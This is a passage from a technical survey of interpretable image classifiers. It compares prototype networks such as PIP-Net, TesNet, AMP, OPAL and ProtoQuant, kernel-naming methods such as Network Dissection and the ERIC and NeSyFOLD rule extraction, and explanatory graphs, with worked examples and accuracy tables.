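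PIP-Net applies softmax across the channels at each position, so the values of every latent patch add up to 1. Raw values of 4, 1 and 0 become 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Raw values of 4, 4 and 0 become 0.50, 0.50 and 0.01, so two channels that respond to the same patch halve each other's score. Max pooling then keeps the highest value s_k of each channel k, and the score of a class c is

score_c = w_c1 · s_1 + w_c2 · s_2 + … + w_cK · s_K

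where no weight is negative and most are zero. As *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) notes in its account of the method, a prototype can thus add evidence for a class but never subtract it. Any number of classes can give weight to the same channel.

Two terms in the training objective shape the channels before the network learns any classes. The alignment loss compares two altered copies of each image and is lower when matching patches activate the same channel. The tanh loss penalizes any channel that stays inactive throughout a batch of images. Without it, the network could minimize the alignment loss by assigning every patch to one channel. A later stage adds the classification loss and trains the whole network.

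PIP-Net thus applies the one-to-one assumption to single kernels again. Softmax supports half of this assumption by discouraging several channels from responding to the same patch. But because it acts on each patch separately, it doesn't discourage one channel from responding to a beak in one patch and a wing in another. The alignment loss doesn't either, because it only compares two copies of the same patch. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes that don't represent a clear concept.

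### Prototype collapse

In prototype collapse, several prototypes of a class represent the same part. An explanation may then list five matches for a woodpecker that all show its head. The summed score counts the head five times, as if each match were separate evidence.

ProtoPNet's cluster cost permits this because one good match per photograph satisfies it. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose neural collapse as a deeper cause. Late in training, cross-entropy tends to pull the features of a class's images towards a single average. Jia and colleagues apply this to latent patches and argue that all prototypes of a class must end up at the same average.

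Their argument describes an extreme case that cannot occur in a working prototype network. If every patch of a woodpecker photograph had the same vector, no choice of prototypes could distinguish the bird's head from its wing. A milder version of the claim is more plausible. Cross-entropy rewards using whichever part best identifies the species, but it doesn't reward using a second part once the first is enough.

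#### Penalties for overlapping directions

TesNet tries to prevent collapse by making the prototypes of a class orthogonal, that is, at right angles to one another. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, write the ten prototypes of class c as the rows of a matrix B_c, scale each to length 1, and add a penalty to the training objective:

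L_orth = sum over classes of ‖B_c B_cᵀ − I‖²

The entries of B_c B_cᵀ are the dot products between prototypes, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Two unit-length prototypes add 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 to the loss if their dot product is 0.8, and nothing if they are orthogonal.

The ten prototypes of a class span a subspace, which contains every weighted combination of them. Another term pushes the subspaces of different classes apart by increasing the distance between them,

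d(c₁, c₂) = ‖B_c₁ᵀ B_c₁ − B_c₂ᵀ B_c₂‖ / √2

TesNet's space is too small to separate all 200 species completely. It uses 64 channels with most backbones, which leaves room for only six mutually orthogonal sets of ten vectors.

Most of TesNet's measured gain in accuracy comes from separating the classes. Adding the orthogonality penalty changed accuracy on cropped bird images by between −1.3 and +0.7 points, depending on the backbone. Separating the class subspaces as well then raised it by 0.7 to 2.4 points. With ResNet-34, the full TesNet reached 82.8%, compared with 78.6% for ProtoPNet in the same experiments.

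Like ProtoPNet, TesNet projects its prototypes onto real training patches. These patches are rarely orthogonal, so projection can partly undo the effect of the orthogonality penalty. The same conflict arises in any network designed to have prototypes that are both exactly orthogonal and exact copies of training patches.

#### Prototypes with movable parts

*Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) builds on TesNet to address a different weakness. A rigid prototype that covers several grid positions matches a bird only when the bird's parts are arranged as in the training photograph, so a turned head is enough to prevent a match.

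A deformable prototype consists of four or nine vectors, each of which can move. For every position on the grid, a small learned function looks at the image and outputs a horizontal and a vertical shift for each part. The network then compares each part with the features at its shifted position and adds up the results:

g(a, b) = sum over parts (m, n) of p_mn · z at (a + m + Δ₁, b + n + Δ₂)

Here (a, b) is the prototype's centre, m and n give a part's usual place relative to it, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the shifts. All vectors in a nine-part prototype have length 1/3, so each part can contribute at most 1/9, and a perfect match scores 1. The score depends only on the angles between vectors, so a part cannot dominate just because its numbers are large.

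Shifts are usually fractions of a grid cell, so the network has to estimate features between cells. Ordinary averaging would shorten the vectors. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. Donnelly and colleagues instead average the squared entries and take square roots, which gives (0.71, 0.71) and keeps the length at 1. During training, they also artificially raise the scores of wrong-class prototypes, so the network has to separate the classes by a wider angle.

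Movable parts show which smaller regions make up a match. The shifts alone do not prevent collapse, though, because two parts could move to the same place.

#### Exactly orthogonal prototypes

A penalty such as TesNet's can lose out to cross-entropy if overlapping prototypes classify better. Jia and colleagues therefore replace it with a strict constraint in their network, AMP (Adaptive Manifold Prototypes). The prototypes of a class are the columns of a matrix U that must always satisfy

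Uᵀ U = I

The set of all such matrices is the Stiefel manifold. No two columns can be identical, because that would produce a 1 off the diagonal. To maintain the constraint, training first removes the part of each update that would lead off the manifold, then uses QR factorisation to make the columns exactly orthonormal again.

For a latent patch f, prototype k contributes σ_k (u_k · f)², where u_k is a column of U and σ_k is a learned, non-negative weight. Each class starts with ten prototypes. A constant pull towards zero on each σ_k switches off prototypes that bring too little benefit, and most bird photographs end up with three active prototypes. Because the dot product is squared, a patch that points directly away from a prototype scores as highly as one that matches it, which fits poorly with "this looks like that".

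Orthogonal prototypes still need not correspond to separate parts. For the patch f = (0.6, 0.8) and equal weights of 1, the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) contribute 0.36 and 0.64. If both prototypes are rotated by 45 degrees, they contribute 0.98 and 0.02, but the total is still 1. Classification alone therefore gives little reason to prefer one pair over the other, although they give very different explanations. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and add two penalties to reduce it, one for heat maps that spread over the image and one for heat maps that overlap.

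Removing the constraint on U lowered accuracy on birds from 88.4% to 85.2%. It also lowered consistency, a measure of how regularly a prototype falls on the same annotated part across images, from 76.8 to 65.0. Removing the penalty on spread-out heat maps lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and consistency by 3.6. The constraint has a substantial effect, but neither accuracy nor consistency measures how many prototypes fall in the same place.

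### Simpler training in 2026

Carretero and colleagues did count this, and their result limits how much can be credited to orthogonality. Their network, OPAL (Orthonormal Prototype Alignment Learning), gives each class its own five channels, for a total of 1,000 across the bird classes. Each prototype is one axis of this 1,000-dimensional space and is fixed before training, so the network learns only which image parts activate which channel.

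As in PIP-Net, OPAL applies softmax across the channels at every position, then uses max pooling to keep each channel's highest value. It scales the resulting 1,000 numbers to a vector z of unit length and compares z with a fixed anchor a_c for each class, whose entries are 1/√5 for the class's own five channels and 0 for the rest. The class score is −‖z − a_c‖. Evidence spread evenly over the five channels is 2.2 times as similar to the anchor as evidence of the same total strength in a single channel, so the score rewards using all five prototypes.

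To measure collapse, Carretero and colleagues count the different grid cells in which a class's prototypes peak:

collapse = 1 − (number of different cells − 1) / (number of prototypes − 1)

The score is 0% if five prototypes peak in five cells, 50% if they peak in three, and 100% if they all peak in one. On birds, OPAL's average was 1.7% with the softmax and 77.3% without it. The prototypes were perfectly orthogonal even without the softmax, but this only made the channels different in the network's coordinates. The softmax made them respond to different places. A low score does not guarantee that the prototypes respond to different parts of the bird, since two neighbouring cells can both lie on the head.

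Carretero and colleagues also prove that if a space has K dimensions and K orthonormal prototypes without negative entries, the prototypes must be the axes. Products of non-negative numbers cannot cancel, so two such prototypes are orthogonal only if they have no channel in common. In this setting, keeping prototypes fully distinct means giving each its own kernel.

OPAL trains in a single stage using only the cross-entropy loss, whereas ProtoPNet alternates between stages and balances several loss terms. The tradeoff is that each class in OPAL needs its own channels, even for attributes that recur across classes.

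*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) simplifies training by freezing the kernels in the backbone of a trained classifier. It then learns a codebook, which is a list of typical latent patches. Each patch z is assigned to the code c with the highest cosine similarity to it, and training reduces the average of ‖z − c‖², which moves each code towards the middle of its group. This stage uses no class labels. Afterwards the network learns non-negative weights from codes to classes, with softmax and max pooling as in PIP-Net. Freezing the backbone roughly halves the time each pass through the training data takes.

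Janusz and colleagues describe the codes as grounded in the training images. However, a code is roughly the average of many patches and may not equal any of them, so its picture shows patches that are close to it, whereas ProtoPNet displays an exact copy.

Keeping the frozen network's accuracy also takes many codes. ProtoQuant reached 87.8% on birds with all its codes, but only 67.2% when each species was limited to ten. Further training after this reduction brought accuracy back to 86.1%. Short explanations are therefore possible, but the frozen features alone do not provide them.

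The table compares the designs, with ProtoPNet for reference.

| Network | What a prototype is | Classes that may use it | How it enters the decision | What keeps it distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | A training image's latent patch | One | Weighted sum | Separation cost between classes |
| ProtoPShare | A training image's latent patch | Several, after merging | Weighted sum | Merging of prototypes that score alike |
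| ProtoPool | A training image's latent patch | Several, through slots | Weighted sum of slot scores | Penalty on repeats within a class |
| ProtoTree | A training image's latent patch | All | Test at a branching point | No separate term |
| PIP-Net | A channel | Any number | Sparse non-negative sum | Softmax across channels |
| TesNet | A latent patch near a learned direction | One | Weighted sum | Orthogonality penalty and separate class subspaces |
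| Deformable ProtoPNet | Four or nine movable vectors | One | Weighted sum | Wider angles between classes |
| AMP | A column of an orthonormal matrix | One | Non-negative sum of squares | Exact orthogonality and heat-map penalties |
| ProtoQuant | A code for a group of latent patches | Any number | Non-negative sum | Orthogonal starting values and softmax across codes |
| OPAL | A channel with a fixed axis | One | Distance to a class anchor | Fixed axes and softmax across channels |

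### Accuracy in 2026

Backbone and cropping can affect scores more than the choice of prototype method. With three backbones, single TesNet networks scored 3.9 to 5.0 points higher on birds cropped to their bounding boxes than on full photographs. The next table therefore gives the conditions for each result on CUB-200-2011, along with the plain network that the same researchers trained.

| Network | Backbone and its first training data | Images | Accuracy (%) | Plain network (%) |
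|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | Box crop, 448 pixels | 88.4 | 85.1 |
| AMP | DenseNet-161, ImageNet | Box crop, 448 pixels | 87.8 | 84.5 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny, ImageNet | 224 pixels, no box crop reported | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| OPAL | EfficientNet-V2 L, ImageNet | Box crop, 224 pixels | 86.9 | 84.1 |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny, ImageNet | Box crop, 224 pixels | 85.6 | 84.2 |
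| OPAL | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Box crop, 224 pixels | 80.8 | 72.6 |

AMP has the highest figure, helped by larger images and, for ResNet-50, by pretraining on wildlife images. PMG, a network without prototypes, reached 89.2% under the same conditions.

Reported accuracy varies as much for plain networks as for prototype networks. Carretero and colleagues report 84.2% for ConvNeXt-Tiny and Janusz and colleagues report 88.4%, although only Carretero and colleagues report cropping the images to the birds. Both groups list PIP-Net with this backbone at 84.3%, so it appears to match a plain network in one comparison and to be four points worse in the other. OPAL's gain of 8.2 points with ResNet-50 is also measured from a low baseline, since Chen and colleagues got 82.3% from the smaller ResNet-34 on cropped birds in 2019. Prototype networks now come within about a point of strong plain networks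 on this dataset, but the evidence that prototypes raise accuracy depends on comparisons with weak baselines.

For a long time, these methods could not handle ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals. ProtoQuant reached 82.9% accuracy with ConvNeXt-Large (1.3 points below the plain network), 80.1% with the vision transformer ViT-B/16 (0.6 points below) and 77.9% with ResNet-50 (3.0 points below). InfoDisent, an earlier prototype method that also freezes the backbone, had reached 67.8% with ResNet-50. OPAL reached 76.1% with ConvNeXt-Tiny, 0.6 points below the plain network. The ProtoQuant and OPAL groups do not report cropping ImageNet photographs to bounding boxes.

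## The view that each kernel can be read as one concept

PIP-Net and OPAL are designed to turn single channels into prototypes. A bolder view is that ordinary training already produces kernels that people can name one by one. The best evidence comes from networks that classify scenes such as bedrooms and streets, because scenes consist of objects with everyday names.

### Object detectors in scene classifiers

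Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared two networks of the same design. One had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, and the other to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. The scene network was trained only on scene labels such as "bedroom", with no labels for the objects in the photographs or their locations.

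They first tested what the scene network needs to recognise a scene. They took correctly classified photographs in which people had outlined every object, and repeatedly removed the object whose loss least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed was among the last things left in 87% of bedroom photographs, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of bookstore photographs.

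To find the region of an image that activates a kernel, researchers covered a small square at about 5,000 places in turn and recorded how the activation changed. For kernels in the last convolutional layer, this region averaged about 72 pixels wide, although the theoretical receptive field is 195 pixels wide. A region about 72 pixels wide can isolate a lamp or a face.

Online workers then looked at the 60 image regions that most activated each kernel, described in their own words what the regions had in common, and marked those that didn't fit. In each layer, about 60% of the kernels had a name that fitted more than three quarters of their regions. Workers mostly named colours and simple shapes for early kernels, and more often named objects for late ones. The scene network had more object detectors than the network trained on object labels.

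Object detectors seem to arise because they help the network recognise scenes. Zhou and colleagues counted how many kernels detected each kind of object. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the object was the most useful one for recognising a scene, but only 0.54 with how often the object appeared in the photographs.

These results better support the claim that each kernel stands for one concept than the claim that no two kernels share a concept. Many kernels had a clear name, but 15 of them detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Each lamp kernel preferred a particular type of lamp, so more specific names might give each its own concept. Another 115 of the 256 kernels in the last layer detected no object. And since the workers saw only the strongest activations, they could not notice if a "lamp" kernel also responded more weakly to something else.

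### Matching kernels to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the workers with a measurement. They combined several datasets into a collection called Broden, in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. Their method tests how well each kernel detects each concept in Broden.

For a kernel k, the method first finds the activation level that the kernel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It then enlarges the kernel's channel to the size of each image and keeps the region M above that level. Finally, it compares M with the region L that people marked as concept c:

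IoU(k, c) = (pixels in both M and L, over all images) / (pixels in M or L or both, over all images)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a kernel highlights 1,000 pixels, beaks cover 1,500 and the two overlap in 500, the union is 2,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a kernel a detector of a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04.

That threshold is low, since two equally large regions need to share only about 8% of their pixels to meet it. One reason for setting it so low is that a kernel's region covers very little of the dataset, so even a perfect detector of something that fills 5% of all pixels could score only about 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how networks rank.

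A kernel can meet the threshold for several concepts, but the method keeps only the best match. It scores a layer by counting the different concepts assigned to at least one kernel. A high count therefore shows that many kernels match some concept, but a kernel that detects both beaks and claws counts the same as one that detects only beaks.

Human raters mostly accepted the automatic names. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older and smaller network than VGG-16, they could agree on a description for 194 of 256 kernels. For these kernels, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names, partly because Broden has few words for what early kernels respond to.

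Adding kernels to a layer increases the number of concepts they detect, but only up to a point. Bau and colleagues enlarged AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 kernels and found detectors for many more concepts, with almost the same accuracy. Enlarging it further to 1,024 and 2,048 kernels added few new concepts.

The method also depends on its vocabulary. Chen and colleagues chose not to use it on ProtoPNet because a network that tells bird species apart may detect things that Broden has no label for. In their survey of concept explanations, Lee and colleagues describe a later method, CLIP-Dissect, that needs no marked regions. It uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one shared space, to pick from 20,000 common English words the one that best matches a kernel's top images.

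### Rotating the channels

A more basic objection to naming kernels comes from earlier reports that random mixtures of units in a high layer look just as meaningful as the units themselves. If that were generally true, a kernel called "lamp" would have no special status, and one could find equally good names for any set of mixtures.

Bau and colleagues tested this view by multiplying the latent patch at each position by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new channel is a mixture of the 256 old ones. Suppose a network has two channels, with values (1, 0) for a wing and (0, 1) for a beak. A rotation by 45 degrees changes these to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second channel now has the same value for both parts, and neither channel responds to wings alone.

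Rotation loses no information, because Qᵀ undoes it. If g is the rest of the network and r is a rotated patch, then g(Qᵀr) is exactly the original output. The rotated network is therefore as accurate as the original, and any difference in how well its channels match concepts must come from the choice of axes.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer concepts with a detector, and the count fell steadily as the angle of rotation grew. At least in this layer, single kernels are much more meaningful than random mixtures of them.

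A likely reason is that ReLU acts on each channel separately, which makes the network's own axes special during training. A further hint comes from batch normalization, a common technique that rescales each channel. It raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but clearly reduced the number of concept detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling lets training rotate the axes more easily.

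Random mixtures are a weak comparison, though, since each one blends all 256 kernels. The experiment does not show whether a well-chosen mixture of a few kernels would match "lamp" better than any single kernel does, and Lee and colleagues cite work in which such combinations did better. Reading kernels as concepts also requires kernels to match concepts well enough to be named after them, which is a stronger requirement than matching them better than random mixtures do.

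### From kernels to logical rules

If kernels can be named after concepts, one can try to rewrite a network's decision as a logical argument about those concepts. ERIC does this in four steps, without changing the trained network.

The first step turns every kernel into a switch. For each image, ERIC adds up the absolute values in the kernel's channel, a sum called the L1 norm. The kernel counts as "on" if this sum is greater than its average over the n training images:

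θ_k = (‖A_1k‖ + ‖A_2k‖ + … + ‖A_nk‖) / n

where A_ik is the channel of kernel k for image i. The sum ignores where the activation occurs and how concentrated it is. In a channel with 49 positions, a faint 0.1 everywhere gives 4.9, while a strong 4 at a single position gives only 4. A kernel that finds one small object may therefore count as "off", and one that responds weakly to the whole background may count as "on".

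In the second step, ERIC builds a decision tree from the on/off values and the classes that the network predicts. Each split divides the images by whether a certain kernel is on. ERIC chooses the kernel that best separates the classes according to the Gini index, a measure of mixture equal to 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. A group with equal numbers of three scenes has a Gini index of 0.67, and a group with only streets has 0. Townsend and colleagues limited the tree's depth to five and stopped splitting when a branch held less than 1% of its parent's images.

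In the third step, ERIC reads the rules off the tree. Each path becomes a rule whose conditions are the answers along the way, joined by "and". A "no" becomes a negation, such as "not kernel 500". ERIC then simplifies the list. If "A and B" and "A and not B" both lead to "street", it replaces them with a single rule whose only condition is A.

So far the kernels have only arbitrary letter codes. In the last step, a person names each kernel in the rules after looking at the ten training images with the highest norm for that kernel.

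Townsend and colleagues tried this on photographs of five road scenes: desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street. They trained a VGG-16 network on each of the ten possible sets of three scenes and extracted rules from its last convolutional layer, which has 512 kernels. For the set of desert road, forest road and street, the images that activated each kernel most strongly showed crowds of people for kernel 334, tree trunks for kernel 28, and desert with patches of grass for kernel 500. Kernel 269 was harder to interpret because its images had various things in the centre, such as a car, a lake or planks of wood, and its label was "TreesMisc".

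One of the rules, with names filled in, is

crowd and not grass → street

Suppose the "crowd" kernel has an average norm of 50 and the "grass" kernel an average of 40. A new photograph gives norms of 70 and 25. The first kernel is on and the second is off, so the rule classifies the photograph as a street.

The rule is poor as general knowledge, since people also gather in fields and some streets have lawns. Townsend and colleagues defend it as a fair description of a network trained only on images of three kinds of road. They also show a forest photograph, with people and no visible grass, that the rule wrongly labels a street. The original network made the same mistake, which suggests that the rule reflects something about how the network works.

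The images still don't fully support the names. The "grass" kernel responds mostly to desert photographs, so "not grass" could just as well mean "not this type of desert". Likewise, the top images for the "crowd" kernel all come from the street class. With other names, the same rule would read "looks like one type of street and not like one type of desert, therefore street", which is less informative but fits the evidence equally well.

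### How well the rules match the network

The table shows the test results for three of the ten sets of scenes. A literal is a kernel or its negation.

| Scenes | Network (%) | Rules (%) | Number of rules | Different literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, forest road, street | 94.7 | 90.3 | 25 | 33 |
| Desert road, forest road, highway | 81.5 | 81.4 | 36 | 48 |
| Driveway, forest road, street | 90.9 | 69.6 | 33 | 47 |

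The first set gave the most accurate rules. They use at most 33 of the 512 kernels, but they have 127 conditions in total, so they are slow to read. The last set gave the least accurate rules, which lost 21.3 points. The average loss over all ten sets was 9.5 points. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Rules from higher layers were generally more accurate. When Townsend and colleagues extracted rules for several layers at once, so that the "crowd" kernel was itself defined by a rule about kernels in earlier layers, accuracy fell and the program grew exponentially.

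These figures show that the on/off states of a few dozen kernels often contain much of the information the network uses to classify a scene. They do not test whether the kernels' names are accurate. ERIC computes its predictions before anyone labels a kernel, so the one-to-one assumption matters only when a person reads the rules. The accuracy would be 90.3% whether kernel 334 detected crowds, both crowds and bicycles, or something people have no word for.

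### Smaller rule sets

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) follows the same plan with a different algorithm, which learns general rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly, except penguins". The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies determines the class. One rule, with names filled in for the kernels, classifies a photograph as a bathroom if it shows a bathtub and no bed, and no listed exception applies.

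The threshold for "on" also changes slightly, to 0.6 times the kernel's average norm plus 0.7 times its standard deviation, so a kernel whose activations vary a lot needs a higher activation relative to its average to count as on.

Padalkar and colleagues also ran their method on networks that they had trained further with Elite BackProp, which ties each class to a few kernels that activate strongly for it and discourages activation in the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the total number of conditions in brackets.

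| Task | Network | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97 | 89 (52) | 92 (28) | 92 (12) |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96 | 90 (127) | 92 (26) | 91 (7) |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89 | 75 (176) | 79 (60) | 78 (23) |
| Five kinds of room | 85 | 63 (171) | 64 (131) | 67 (30) |
| Ten kinds of room | 70 | 36 (208) | 42 (131) | 44 (65) |
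| 43 traffic signs | 98 | 73 (626) | 75 (418) | 85 (99) |

The shorter rule sets are an improvement, because seven conditions for three road scenes are few enough to keep in mind. The gain in accuracy over ERIC is less certain, because each group trained its own networks, and those in the NeSyFOLD experiments, which started from ImageNet weights, were more accurate to begin with. On desert road, driveway and highway, ERIC lost 8.6 points compared with its own network, and NeSyFOLD lost 10 compared with its own. On desert road, forest road and street, ERIC lost 4.4 points and NeSyFOLD lost 4.

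All versions get much worse as the number of classes grows. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the conversion to on/off values, which discards more information when more kernels matter. Fidelity, the share of images for which the rules and the original network give the same answer, falls from 93% for two kinds of room to 46% for ten. With ten kinds, the rules disagree with the network more often than not, so they cannot explain it. They can still replace its last layers and serve as a built-in explanation of the resulting new classifier, but that classifier is right only 42% of the time.

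NeSyFOLD names its kernels automatically. It takes the ten images that most activate a kernel, keeps the region where the kernel is active, and scores each marked concept by the share of that region it fills. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, and the user allows a margin of 0.1, the kernel's name becomes "cabinets1_door1". The number after "cabinets" distinguishes this kernel from others that also detect cabinets. Large things such as walls therefore tend to score higher, because they fill more of the region.

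Such a name abandons the one-to-one assumption in both directions, since a kernel can have several concepts and a concept can have several kernels. It also makes the explanation vaguer, because a reader who sees "cabinets or door" in a rule cannot tell which of the two was in the photograph. Padalkar and colleagues checked the names by hand and counted a name as correct if at least one of its concepts was visible in the kernel's region. Wider margins therefore improved the results by producing longer names, even though the kernels had not changed.

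### Groups of kernels as one symbol

If several kernels detect the same thing, a rule learner may use several conditions to represent it. Padalkar and Gupta (2023), in *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore treat a group of kernels as a single on/off unit.

To build the group for a kernel, they take its ten most activating images and compute the cosine similarity between its channel and every other kernel's channel on those images. The similarity is 1 when two channels are active in the same places in the same proportions, and 0 when they are never active in the same place. Every kernel with an average similarity above 0.8 joins the group. A group counts as "on" when the average norm of its members is high enough. Each kernel starts its own group, so 512 kernels give 512 groups, many of which can overlap.

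Grouping reduced the conditions from 28 to 11 for bathroom and bedroom, and from 131 to 83 for five kinds of room. Accuracy was about one point higher in both cases. With ten kinds of room, the rule learner found no rules in two of five runs without grouping and in one of five with it. Average accuracy was 20% without grouping and 30% with it. NeSyFOLD's 42% for this task, in the table above, comes from a later version that learned its rules only from the 10% of images in each class that the network classified most confidently.

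Grouping kernels helps when a concept is spread over several of them, but it doesn't separate concepts that share a kernel. It can also combine concepts that were in separate kernels. For example, a kernel for beaks and a kernel for the dark patch around the beak are active in nearly the same place, so they may end up in one group.

In *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021) instead divided the kernels into groups before training and encouraged each group to learn one concept. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) noted that extracted rules are often less accurate than the original network, and they also changed the kernels.

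The view that kernels are natural concept detectors remains common. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes them this way and counts this as an advantage of convolutional networks over transformers, a newer design without such kernels. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (2025) extends the method to transformers by learning rules from sparse concept activations. The resulting classifier was 5.14% more accurate than the standard transformer, so on/off rules need not reduce accuracy when the units are trained to suit them.

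### Whether prototype networks make the same assumption

Townsend and colleagues attribute the one-to-one assumption to ProtoPNet too, although in ProtoPNet it applies only to whole prototypes. Padalkar and colleagues repeat the claim about ProtoPNet and add that NeSyFOLD makes no such assumption. The confusion is understandable because Chen and colleagues describe their prototypes as convolutional filters, but these filters are the kernels of the prototype layer, not the ordinary kernels that ERIC names.

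A rotation like the one in the AlexNet experiment shows why ProtoPNet's single channels need no meaning. Rotating all latent patches and prototypes together leaves the squared distances between them unchanged:

‖Qz − Qp‖² = (z − p)ᵀ QᵀQ (z − p) = ‖z − p‖²

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. For example, the prototype (0.9, 0.1) and the patch (0.8, 0.1) have a squared distance of 0.01. After a rotation by 45 degrees they become about (0.57, 0.71) and (0.49, 0.64), and both channels now differ by 0.07. The squared distance is 0.07² + 0.07², which is again 0.01.

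ProtoPNet's similarity scores, class scores, cluster and separation costs, and choice of patch in prototype projection all depend only on distances between image patches and prototypes in the latent space. Rotating that space would make each channel a mixture of the old ones but preserve the distances, so every explanation ProtoPNet gives would stay the same. These explanations therefore don't require any single channel to have a meaning.

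The many-to-many toy network from the beginning illustrates this. Its patches were (0.8, 0.6, 0) for a wing, (0, 0.7, 0.7) for a beak and (0.6, 0, 0.8) for red, so every kernel responded to two concepts. A prototype equal to the wing patch has a squared distance of 0 from the wing, 1.14 from the beak and 1.04 from red, so it singles out the wing even though no kernel does. ERIC's switches, applied to the same three kernels, would confuse the three concepts.

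ProtoPNet's channels may still be less arbitrary than random mixtures. Its last convolutional layer uses a sigmoid, which squeezes each channel's values into the range from 0 to 1. Most rotations of the channel axes would push some values outside that range, so the axes are not interchangeable during training. The channels may be partly readable, as in AlexNet, but ProtoPNet's explanations do not depend on this.

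Even for whole prototypes, ProtoPNet needs only half of the assumption. Each prototype should stand for one concept, but a concept can have several prototypes. Having kernels that each stand for one concept would not guarantee that prototypes do too. In a network with one kernel for wings, one for beaks and one for red, a patch with a red wing might have the activations (0.9, 0, 0.9). A prototype copied from that patch stands for "red wing", and the user cannot tell from its picture whether the shape or the colour matters more.

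The same analysis applies to most of ProtoPNet's successors. TesNet and AMP compare directions instead of distances, but a shared rotation also preserves the angles between vectors.

PIP-Net is different because it takes the highest value of each channel separately. Suppose a wing patch has the values (0.9, 0.1) and a beak patch has (0.1, 0.9). A photograph with both parts gives maxima of 0.9 and 0.9, and a photograph with only the wing gives 0.9 and 0.1. Rotating the two vectors by 45 degrees changes them to (0.57, 0.71) and (−0.57, 0.71). Both photographs then have maxima of 0.57 and 0.71, so they get the same class scores. PIP-Net's decisions therefore depend on the individual channels, and its explanations can be no clearer than the meanings of those channels.

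Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) also rely on single kernels in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, but they train each high-layer kernel to represent a specific object part instead of assuming it will do so without that training. The table lists where each method needs a unit to have a clear meaning.

| Method | What stands for a concept | Layer | Does a single ordinary kernel need a meaning? |
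|---|---|---|---|
| ERIC | A kernel that is on or off | Last convolutional layer | Yes, exactly one |
| NeSyFOLD | A kernel that is on or off | Last convolutional layer | Yes, but possibly several |
| NeSyFOLD with grouping | A group of kernels | Last convolutional layer | No, the group does |
| Network of Zhang and colleagues | A kernel trained for one part | A high convolutional layer | Yes, exactly one |
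| ProtoPNet, TesNet, AMP | A vector across all channels | Prototype layer | No |
| PIP-Net, OPAL | A channel | Last feature map | Yes, exactly one |

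## The view that kernels mix parts and a graph should separate them

In a network trained to recognise horses, one kernel in a high layer may respond to both the head and the neck. Any single label, such as "head", would then be wrong for some of the kernel's activations. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018) concludes that explanations should refer to part patterns instead of kernels.

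A part pattern is a group of activations of one kernel that keeps a stable position relative to other patterns. A kernel that responds to both the head and the neck of a horse would have one pattern for each. The explanatory graph arranges these patterns in layers. It is a post-hoc explanation, so it leaves the network's weights unchanged. Nobody has to mark heads or necks in the training images.

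### The case against whole kernels

Zhang and colleagues argue that most earlier methods assume a kernel represents one concept, and that common ways of inspecting kernels can hide when a kernel mixes parts. Network Dissection uses only the strongest activations, so a kernel that responds strongly to heads and more weakly to necks may look like a pure head detector. Activation maximization produces only one of several possible images, so it also tends to show one pattern and miss the others.

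But weaker activations are hard to interpret because many are noise or responses to texture. Zhang and colleagues use position to separate parts from noise. If an activation marks a horse's ear, other kernels should respond to the face nearby, and the distance between the two should be about the same in every photograph. An activation on a fence behind the horse has no other activations at a consistent distance from it.

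A kernel that mixes a horse's head and neck is a milder case than the earlier example of cats and cars, since the label "front of a horse" could cover both parts. Splitting the kernel would still make explanations more precise.

### Layers, nodes and edges

Each layer of the graph corresponds to a layer of the network. For VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues use the ninth, tenth, twelfth and thirteenth convolutional layers, each of which has 512 kernels. They split every kernel into a fixed number of nodes, one for each part pattern. Kernels in the two lower layers get 40 nodes each, and kernels in the two upper layers get 20:

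512 × (40 + 40 + 20 + 20) = 61,440 nodes

For a 224×224-pixel photograph, the channels of these four layers contain about a million numbers before pooling, or 16 per node. The graph for a ResNet uses three layers with 128, 256 and 512 kernels. Each kernel in those layers gets 40, 20 or 10 nodes, respectively, for a total of 15,360 nodes.

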